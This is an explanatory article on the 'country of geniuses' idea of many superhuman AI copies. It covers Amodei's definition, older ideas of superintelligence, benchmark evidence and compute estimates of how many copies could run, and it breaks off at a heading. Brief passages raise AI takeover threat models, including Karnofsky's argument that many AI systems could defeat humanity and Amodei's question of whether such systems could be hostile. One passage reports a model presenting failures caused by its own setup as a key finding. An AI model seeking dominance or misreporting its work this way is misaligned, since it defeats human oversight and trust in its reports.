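# An "army of geniuses": many AI systems that outperform top human experts, and the risks of running them at once

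## Where the idea comes from and what it claims

Some AI developers and researchers expect to build systems that do most intellectual work better than the best human experts, and to run millions of copies at once. This prospect is best known as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used the phrase in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about what such systems might do for medicine, poverty and peace. In January 2026 he published a companion essay on the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which repeats his definition of such systems almost word for word.

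Amodei's claim concerns AI systems that are more skilled than top experts across many fields and that their owners can copy like any other software. Neither superhuman skill nor large numbers of copies is new by itself. Calculators and chess programs have beaten people at narrow tasks for decades, and companies already run huge numbers of copies of less skilled AI models.

### Some terms

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. During *training*, the developer feeds the model text and practice tasks and adjusts the weights in tiny steps so that its output improves. *Inference* is the computation that runs the finished model whenever somebody gives it work. Training costs far more than a single run. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares this to Windows in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes.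 Microsoft spent a great deal to develop Windows, but running it costs a customer very little.

*Compute* means computing capacity. People in the field count it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips. A *token* is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, on average about three quarters of an English word.

An *instance* is one running copy of a trained model. Two people who ask the same chatbot questions at the same moment are, roughly speaking, using two instances. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, so the number of instances depends mostly on how much compute the owner has to run them. An *AI workforce* is all the instances that one owner, or the whole world, can run at once. An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to pursue a task over many steps, whereas a plain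 chatbot only answers questions.

### Amodei's definition, property by property

Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" instead of the more common AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he finds imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction. He expects powerful AI to resemble today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but says it might have a different design or consist of several models working together.

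Amodei's first requirement is that the model be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. He uses "intelligence" to mean general problem-solving ability, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity, and sets aside the dispute over whether that is one ability or several. The model would, for example, be able to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. A single model has to be able to do all of this, which no actual laureate could.

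The model also has every interface that a remote worker has: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can order materials, direct experiments, and take instructions from people as well as give them. Amodei wants the model to do these things better than the most capable humans in the world. This raises the bar, because some of these skills, like managing people, are outside the fields that Nobel Prizes cover.

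The model is also an agent that works autonomously on jobs lasting hours, days or weeks, "in the way a smart employee would", returning with questions when necessary. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory it could design new ones.

In Amodei's description, the resources that trained the model are enough to run millions of instances of it, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He based the speed on AI systems in 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. A rough calculation supports this. A person typing 40 words a minute needs twelve and a half minutes for a 500-word page, nearly 40 times as long as the AI, even without stopping to think. But this comparison covers only reading and writing. Amodei acknowledges that the physical world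 or other software may slow the instances down. For example, an instance would wait as long as a person for a cell culture to grow.

Last, the copies can work independently on unrelated tasks or cooperate as human colleagues would, perhaps with some groups fine-tuned (given extra training) for particular jobs.

Skill, interfaces, autonomy and control of tools are properties of each system that a tester could check on a single instance, while number and cooperation are properties of the group. Speed is also a property of each instance, but it can make up for smaller numbers, since a million instances at ten times human speed get through as much divisible work as ten million at human speed.

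These properties may not arrive together. A model might outperform every living mathematician and still lose track of a job after a day. Or it might pass every test of skill but need so much compute that its owner could run only a few thousand copies. The number of copies in the definition is a forecast about hardware, and Amodei notes that it matches the projected size of computing clusters around 2027.

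The definition doesn't specify the copies' goals or how much they would achieve. Amodei's expectations are more modest than his phrase "country of geniuses" suggests. He thinks such AI would not transform the world within seconds or days, but he finds it equally implausible that it would add very little. Slow experiments, missing data, laws and physics would all limit what it could do.

He wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and in January 2026 that it could be one to two years away. Both times he added that it might take much longer. He bases this mainly on the "scaling laws", the observation that AI systems get predictably better at nearly every measurable cognitive skill as developers add compute and training tasks. He grants that the trend may not continue. He also relies on what he sees inside Anthropic, including the progress of models due in the next few months,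 which outsiders cannot check.

He also runs a company that builds and sells these systems, so he gains if people believe they will soon be extraordinarily capable. He is aware of how this looks, and says Anthropic has long said little about the benefits of AI partly because companies that dwell on them can come across as propagandists. Warnings can serve the same interest, since they also presuppose an extraordinary product. He may still be right, but his confidence shouldn't count for much on its own, and each property needs evidence from other sources.

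### Older versions of the idea

The idea of one machine that outperforms every expert is decades older than the idea of a country of such machines. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, a codebreaker with Alan Turing during the Second World War, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

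That passage is the only part of the paper that the blogger jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, had seen cited. Good opens the paper by declaring that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, which jefftk takes to mean that Good feared humanity would otherwise destroy itself. Good also guessed that the machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Today's models are artificial neural networks, though they run on ordinary digital chips. Good's argument requires only one such machine.

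Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a reading group on the book, introduces them by analogy with the ways to be a better baker: bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones.

- Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A simulated human brain running at ten thousand times normal speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
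- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far outstrips that of any existing organization. Bostrom imagines a planet with a million times Earth's population. If one Newton or Einstein arises per ten billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once.
- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, as far above people as people are above chimpanzees.

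Amodei's country has something of each, but it is mostly the collective kind. Bostrom used "much faster" to mean several factors of ten, and the country's speed of 10 to 100 times human is only one or two. Being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner is also a much smaller advantage than people have over chimpanzees. But the country's millions of first-rate minds would outnumber those on Bostrom's crowded planet. The difference matters in practice because a collective does best at work that can be split into parts. The reading-group guide gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times faster, while ten people searching side by side finish only slightly sooner than one would.

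Much of the writing on AI danger before 2022 focused on a single superintelligence with abilities far beyond those of humans. Karnofsky thought the worry didn't depend on that. He imagined AI systems about as capable as people, able to do whatever a human could do remotely from a computer. He estimated that the first developer could run several hundred million of them, and argued that that many could defeat humanity if they set out to. Amodei's picture lies between the two. Each copy is better than the best human at most things, but none has to be intelligent beyond human comprehension.

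### Fifty million geniuses

To get at the risks, Amodei swaps the software for people. Suppose that a literal country of geniuses appears somewhere in the world around 2027. It has, say, 50 million inhabitants, all of them much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and for every cognitive action that the rest of the world can take, it can take ten. The national security adviser of a major state has to assess the situation. Amodei would have the adviser worry about five things:

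1. Autonomy: what does this country want, is it hostile, and could it dominate the world by force or influence?
2. Misuse for destruction: if its people simply follow instructions, could terrorists or other rogue actors use them to do far more damage?
3. Misuse for seizing power: if a dictator or a company built the country and controls it, could that owner gain dominant power over everyone else?
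4. Economic disruption: even if it trades peacefully, could it cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth to an extreme degree?
5. Indirect effects: could the rapid change that it sets off destabilize the world in other ways?

He thinks a competent official's report would probably call this the most serious national security threat in a century, "possibly ever". Fortune (2026) noted that he did not say which threat of a century ago he had in mind. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the essay as an attempt to jar people and provoke a public debate.

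Amodei's numbers illustrate a situation, and it would be a mistake to rely on them. His definition has "millions" of copies, while this scenario has 50 million, and he doesn't explain how he got that figure. He also writes that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, but in the same sentence gives the country an advantage of only ten to one. Working out how many copies anyone could actually run would take a separate calculation.

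He concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something strange and alien. Copies of one model also start out identical, unlike fifty million people, who would differ from one another and quarrel. And unlike a real country, a datacenter has no territory of its own. It has an owner, falls under a government's jurisdiction and cannot run without power.

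### Country, army, workforce

Calling the AI systems a "country" influences which risks people worry about. A country is a possible rival with its own interests, and other states have to find out what those interests are and perhaps deter it. The word therefore leads naturally to the first of Amodei's questions. It also tends to draw attention away from whoever owns the systems.

An army has a commander, so the worry is who gives the orders and whether anyone in the ranks would refuse a bad one. The phrase "army of geniuses" is harder to attribute than the "country" version, which is Amodei's. Amodei comes close to the army image in his second question, where he describes an obedient population as "a country of mercenaries". Karnofsky also comes close when he compares his AI population to the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. The AI population would be more than a hundred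 times as large.

In the same sentence, Karnofsky compares the army of geniuses with the staff of Google and Intel. This third view treats the AIs as a workforce with an employer. People who think in these terms ask who owns the output, what happens to everyone else's wages, and how a manager could check so much work. Amodei's "smart employee" also fits this view.

"Country", "army" and "workforce" can all describe the same instances on the same chips. Which word fits best depends on whether the copies obey instructions and whose instructions they obey, which the definition of powerful AI leaves open. If they reliably obey, "country" is misleading because it implies that they decide for themselves how to deal with outsiders. "Army" and "workforce" imply control that the owner has yet to establish if the copies have aims of their own.

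## What it means for an AI system to outperform top experts

Amodei's first requirement is that the AI be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. People who argue about whether any system meets it often use different standards. They might expect an AI to beat experts on a test, produce a result that no expert had, do an expert's whole job (including the parts nobody would think to put in an exam), or work so reliably that nobody needs to check it. The best systems of late 2026 do extremely well by some of these standards and badly by others.

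### Beating experts on a test

The best models score close to the maximum on some kinds of test. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in 2026, lists scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out; and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers that had early access to the model, described FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 as completely saturated, meaning that scores have almost no room to rise.

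In early November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a very different test, with tasks from 11 valuable fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12%.

Both numbers can be right, because people build new tests around whatever current models find hard. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give this as one reason test scores are a poor guide to real work. The three work at Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. They add that test makers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train a model specifically to do well on a test. A percentage score also can't show that a model beats experts unless experts took the same test.

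Scores are more useful for comparing models with each other, field by field. Epoch combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and calculates separate versions for mathematics and software. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. So even among the top models, the best system in one field may not be the best in another.

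### Producing a result that no expert had

A new result avoids most of the problems with tests. The developer can't have trained the model on an answer nobody had, and the problem was clearly too hard for the people who had tried it.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an internal model solved or made progress on 372 open problems, mostly in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result used about as much compute as three hours of thinking on ChatGPT Pro.

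Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release a few days later in *On mass-produced math*. They guess that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems (about 234, or 6% of all the problems posed) and settled special cases of another 27%. Most of the 372 results are general proofs. Only 78 are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find just by searching.

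As of October 10, 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. This check rules out mistakes in the reasoning, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, which is a much smaller job.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day. One contained a sign error that broke its argument, and the other two relied on its construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs, and consider this normal for mathematics at the frontier. Three out of 722 is a low failure rate, but papers in the release depend on each other, so an error in one can affect others. For example, the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions,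 which asks whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new results from the release.

Three of the solved problems give an idea of the level.

- **The zeros of the zeta function.** The zeta function is a formula whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. The zeros in question lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, puts all of them on the center line, at 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could rule out only a thin, narrowing sliver at the edges of the strip. The model proved that no zeros lie to the right of 7/8 and therefore, by symmetry, none to the left of 1/8. One consequence is that the number of primes below $x$ differs from the predicted number by roughly $x^{7/8}$ at most.
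- **The Unique Games Conjecture.** This concerns puzzles with many constraints, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The model proved that telling puzzles in which nearly all the constraints can hold at once from puzzles in which almost none can is NP-hard. Roughly, a fast method for it would also solve a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve fast. It follows that for many optimization problems, getting even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard technique does is NP-hard too.
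- **Matrix multiplication.** Multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ grids of numbers the way schools teach it takes about $n^3$ steps. Decades of work had brought this down to about $n^{2.37}$. The model found a method that takes about $n^{2.25}$, with an approach unrelated to the earlier ones.

Leech and colleagues infer that the zeta result needed far more than three hours of compute, because it did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure. Soon after, in November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove a stronger result, the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which puts the zeros on the center line for the zeta function and a family of related functions. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. A person reading one line a second for eight hours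 a day would need more than a year and a half to finish it.

These systems are now better than any human at finding proofs. A solution rate of 6% or 9% is high for problems that specialists had failed to solve, often for decades. No mathematician could solve hundreds out of 4,000 such problems at a few hours apiece.

They are not better at everything mathematicians do, though. OpenAI supplied the problems, each with a precise statement and a clear standard of success, and some of the write-ups are bad. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent years working toward a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The model's paper did something no expert had managed, but the writing would have embarrassed most experts. In texts that Aaronson (2026) quotes in *The Mathocalypse*, Moshkovitz called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She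 complained of irrelevant citations and of claims scattered all over the text, and she found its central construction completely new and bizarre.

### Doing an expert's whole job

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks based on its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch graded the output against a rubric of what it expects from a human doing the same task. A score of 100% meant that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

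The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as two thirds of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier items on the list. Hong and colleagues would have rejected every one of these pieces of work, or sent it back for changes, if a person had submitted it. In one task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.

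By mid-November there were newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six she tested met the employee standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of test scores, so the benchmarks barely reflected a large difference in usefulness at work. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. They did best at analyzing a data center, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

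This is fairly strong evidence that current AI can't replace top experts, because Epoch's standard is a competent employee, not a Nobel laureate. But the evidence comes from one small organization and only 11 tasks, and a pass mark of 100% is severe, since human first drafts get sent back too. The results are also changing quickly. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If the October and November rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month.

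### Doing it reliably

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) instead built a test from questions that people find easy. In one question, the test-taker sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front that have no steam rising from them.

The 544 questions consist of 136 originals, each with three close variants that change names, layout or other surface details. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong during development. At least three of four people also had to solve each original with only pen and paper, which usually took about a minute.

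Each of 18 models then answered every question six times. The single-try score is the share of correct answers. The consistency score is much stricter, because a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in all. If a model gets a question right $c$ times out of six, the chance that four tries picked from those six are all correct is

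$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

and multiplying this figure across the four questions gives the score for the family. A single slip is expensive. Suppose a model gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right. Its single-try score is 96%, but its consistency score is only 33%, because the question with the slip contributes 5/15 and the other three contribute 1 each.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% for consistency. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 97.8% and 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2, which had beaten it easily on Epoch's office tasks, came ninth with 93.4% and 73.7%. Across all the models, about 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as by miscounting objects or misjudging their positions. Giving a model more time to reason helped far less with these errors than with text.

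Most of the failures don't look like a missing skill. When one of the top 12 models made a mistake in a family of four questions, it usually had trouble with only one and answered the other three correctly every time. For example, a model might count the objects correctly in three pictures but miscount them in a fourth that is no harder for a person.

People are not necessarily more reliable. The human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models did on a single try. If human mistakes were random, a person at that level would get 16 answers in a row right only about a fifth of the time. The mistakes probably aren't random, so the real figure would be higher, but it is hard to guess by how much.

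### How long a task can a model finish?

Small error rates matter more as jobs get longer. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and doesn't notice and fix its mistakes, will complete a 100-step job correctly only about 37% of the time.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how well models complete longer tasks. It rates the difficulty of a large set of tasks, many of them in software, by how long each takes a skilled person. Models then attempt the same tasks. They generally succeed less often on the longer ones, so METR can fit a curve to the results and find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's *time horizon*. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though it may well finish them much faster.

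In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, the length of tasks it completed 50% of the time. At an 80% success rate, the horizon fell to 25 minutes, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) shared in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

METR published its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, says that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That rate is consistent with GPT-5's earlier horizon, since going from there to a 40-hour week takes about four doublings, or 15 months, which is how much time had passed. If the week is a 50% horizon,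 as is usual for METR, the models fail about half of such tasks, and the tasks they can complete reliably are a good deal shorter. Some of the human times are now estimates, because the update added tasks far longer than those in the original set.

METR also tested the models on tasks that call for judgment, and they did much worse. In one task, they had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a likely reason. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This training works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and less well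 when success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to show, as in choosing a new research direction. In an evaluation shared with Anthropic before release, METR (2026) likewise found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up on checkable tasks but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

### Is "genius" one property or many?

People who have one of these abilities usually have the others. Someone who can prove an important theorem can certainly count mugs, and can normally tell an interesting question from a dull one. That is why a single word like "genius" can describe a person's abilities, and why Amodei's comparison with a Nobel Prize winner seems so clear.

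Success at one hard task is weaker evidence of broader ability in an AI system than in a person. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra had helped solve long-open problems in mathematics before it scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Yet when Epoch had it run a small pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, when its own setup had caused them. A first-year research student might also set the limit too low, but a good one would probably catch the mistake before writing up the results. Hong and colleagues found that AI systems could come up with promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments worth running.

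*Humanity's First Exam* also supports this. Kelly and colleagues compared how hard 19 categories of question were for people and for models, and found a negative correlation of −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models had counting objects and reading text in images among their worst categories, though these were among the easiest for people. The sample is unusual because the researchers chose only questions that some model had failed, but that alone seems unlikely to have reversed the order of difficulty. An AI matching a person at one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to whether it will match them at others.

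Today's gaps may still close one after another if the scaling laws that Amodei relies on continue to hold. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He still finds it uneven, or "jagged", but thinks the unevenness no longer involves simple errors. The results on images suggest that this is a little too generous.

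For now, outperforming top experts seems better understood as many properties than as one. AI's performance differs within each field, between work that a computer can check and work that needs a person's judgment, which makes it awkward to define outperformance by counting fields. A mathematician, for example, picks problems, proves theorems and explains them to colleagues, and AI has clearly overtaken people only at proving theorems.

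### How much of Amodei's definition has come true

The table covers the requirements that a tester could check on a single instance, as of December 2026.

| Requirement | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Partly met | True of proving theorems, but weak on research judgment and unproven in most other fields |
| Has the interfaces of a remote worker | Largely met | Models read text and images, browse the web and operate a computer |
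| Uses them better than the most capable humans | Unmet | Models still misread simple images and fall short of Epoch's employees |
| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | Partly met | Models can finish some week-long tasks with checkable answers, but not dependably |
| Asks for clarification when it needs to, as a smart employee would | Unmet or unclear | Models tend to stick with a first attempt and can mistake their own errors for findings |
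| Controls tools, robots and laboratory equipment | Partly met | Good with software tools, while the tests by Epoch and METR involve no laboratory work |
| Absorbs information and acts at 10 to 100 times human speed | Partly met | True of reading and writing, but not of work that has to wait for the outside world |

Someone who cares mostly about mathematics could fairly mark the first row as met. An employer who wants to hand over a research project and come back a month later would care more about the fourth and fifth rows, which are still not met.

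The verdicts also lag behind the laboratories' internal systems. Kinniment and colleagues tested publicly available models, whereas the October proofs came from a model that OpenAI had not released. An internal system that good at proofs may also have better judgment than the public models, but outsiders can't tell.

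## How many copies could run at once

Amodei's definition includes millions of instances, and his thought experiment has 50 million. Such numbers are conceivable because training a model takes far more computation than running one instance of it. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train and needs about $3.5 \times 10^{11}$ to produce one token. The same amount of computation used to train it could produce about 900 billion tokens, or nearly seven million novels of 100,000 words. The chips remain available after training, so a developer that can train a model can also run many instances of it and spread the cost of training over them.

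Stewart Hunter and Taylor, who took up the question in 2024 for a BlueDot Impact course on AI governance, write the number of copies as a division:

$$\text{number of copies} = \frac{\text{available compute}}{\text{compute needed to run one copy}}$$

Nobody knows how many copies of a powerful AI could run at once, and one set of estimates ranges from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions. Tens of thousands of copies would be about as many workers as there are professionals in a mid-sized city. A hundred million, each as productive as a typical American worker, would come close to doubling the US workforce.

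### Three ways to fill in the formula

In his essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky estimated how many copies a developer could run by reusing the compute that trained the AI. He supposed that the first AI able to do any remote worker's job would take $10^{30}$ operations to train and $10^{14}$ operations a second to run. He adapted both numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which she reasons from the computing power of the human brain. Dividing the training figure by the running figure gives $10^{16}$ seconds of work, or about 300 million years, so the developer could run 300 million copies for a year. He had in mind a date around 2036, and his training figure was about ten times the compute that Cotra expected by then.

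The words "for a year" matter because $10^{30}$ operations is a total amount of computation. The number of copies that can run at once depends on how fast the chips can perform those operations. If the training had lasted 100 days, the same chips could run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

The second method also uses the brain as a yardstick but starts from hardware that exists. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100 equivalents for inference, enough for roughly $10^{25}$ operations a day. One common guess is that a human brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ operations a second. OpenAI could then have run

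$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^{15} \times 86{,}400} \approx 116{,}000$$

brains, which Epoch rounds to 100,000. The guess about the brain could easily be off by a factor of ten. It's also unclear why a language model should need as much computation as a brain does to draft the same memo.

Epoch itself prefers to count tokens, starting with how many OpenAI's models write each day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the hardware could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate based on usage falls in the same range. ChatGPT handles around 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, and customers who reach the model through their own software add another quarter, for a total of about 20 trillion tokens. Epoch's median estimate is 19 trillion.

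Epoch then estimates how many tokens a person gets through in a workday. Counting only what people say or write would leave out most of their thinking, so Epoch assumes that people think at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. On that basis, OpenAI had 79 million *worker-equivalents*, each being the AI output that matches one person's eight-hour day on tasks the AI can do.

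But GPT-5 may get less done with each token than a person does with an equivalent amount of thought. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens for a job that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a full workday would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which would lower the estimate of OpenAI's AI workforce to between 2.4 and 24 million.

Epoch combines the two conversions into a median estimate of 7 million worker-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The median is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but it is not very reliable because the top of the interval is 750 times the bottom.

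Epoch describes the brain-based figure as around 500 times smaller than its own. That looks like a mistake, since 7 million divided by 116,000 is about 60 (or 70 with the rounded figure). Even 60 is too high, because Epoch's figure counts worker-equivalents and the other counts simulated brains. A simulated brain running around the clock does three eight-hour days of work every 24 hours, so 116,000 brains equal about 350,000 worker-equivalents, which makes Epoch's figure about 20 times larger.

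Converting all the methods to the same unit shows where they differ. The token rows use about $5 \times 10^{11}$ operations per token, which is $10^{25}$ operations divided by 19 trillion tokens.

| Method | Operations available per day | Operations for one eight-hour workday | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute reused over a year, around 2036 | $2.7 \times 10^{27}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{18}$ | 950 million |
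| Brain equivalent, OpenAI in 2025 | $10^{25}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{19}$ | 350,000 |
| Tokens at the human thinking rate, OpenAI in 2025 | $10^{25}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{17}$ | 79 million |
| Tokens that GPT-5 used on METR's tasks, OpenAI in 2025 | $10^{25}$ | $4 \times 10^{17}$ to $4 \times 10^{18}$ | 2.4 to 24 million |

Karnofsky's total is so large mainly because he assumed about 270 times as much compute as OpenAI had for inference in 2025. The other rows are all based on the same hardware and differ only in how much compute a day's work is assumed to need.

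The token rows show low compute per workday partly because they cover work that GPT-5 could already do. A model usually needs much more thinking for a job near the limit of its ability, and some jobs are beyond it however many tokens it uses. So the 7 million are workers of GPT-5's quality doing tasks GPT-5 can do, not geniuses. A genius-level model might need far more compute per workday, or less if developers keep finding efficiencies.

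### What the newest chips could run

OpenAI keeps the size of its models secret, so any estimate for them is partly guesswork. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) therefore uses Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model has a trillion weights, with 32 billion active for any one token. Epoch calculated how fast it could write if it ran on all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, the Blackwell generation. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of these chips by the end of 2025.

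The number of copies that can run at once depends heavily on how much text the model has to take into account as it writes. For every new token, the chips fetch the model's weights from memory, along with stored data about all the text the model has processed so far. Longer text means more stored data and more arithmetic, so the same chips can serve fewer requests.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Output tokens per second | Instances at 35 tokens per second | Worker-equivalents |
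|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 220 million to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 65 to 650 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 5 to 54 million |

The first two columns come from Epoch, and the last uses the conversion from METR's tasks. In the bottom row, for example, 500 million tokens a second is 43 trillion a day. That is 5.4 million workdays at 8 million tokens per workday, or 54 million at 0.8 million tokens per workday.

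Epoch treats 25,000 tokens as typical for a request from a coding agent, but coding sessions can easily reach several hundred thousand. An agent that works alone for days, as Amodei's definition requires, needs a long context, so the bottom row probably fits it best.

All of these numbers rest on a stack of assumptions:

- Every Blackwell chip is up and running, and does nothing except serve this one model, day and night. None of them train new models.
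- The chips sit in racks of 72, the model's weights take up only 4 bits each, and every user gets at least 35 tokens a second.
- The chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. Epoch got these percentages by fitting its calculation to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design.
- Kimi K2.6 needs as many tokens per task as GPT-5. This is plausible, since the two score about the same on Epoch's index of capabilities, but nobody has measured it.
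- METR's software tasks can stand in for work in general, and there is enough work to keep every instance busy.

Blackwell chips made up about 40% of the world's AI compute, so the table leaves out more than half of the hardware. But the best models are probably bigger than Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, cost 7.5 times as much per token, and Epoch guesses that it is significantly larger.

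In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents AI chips could run at once. The chips need a special kind of fast memory, and its supply limits how many can be made. Li and Bye therefore estimated the number of chips from projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied it by the number of agents each chip could run. The hardware would support 33 to 171 million agents at once with today's most capable models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. It would support about 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model.

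Li and Bye equate the 33 to 171 million agents with 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the US has about 100 million knowledge workers. Their conversion only counts hours. An agent can run for all 168 hours of a week, which is 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, and they treat each of those hours as equal to an hour of a person's work. By the token method, an instance that writes 35 tokens a second all week equals between half a worker and five workers, so 4.2 is toward the high end.

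### How fast each copy works

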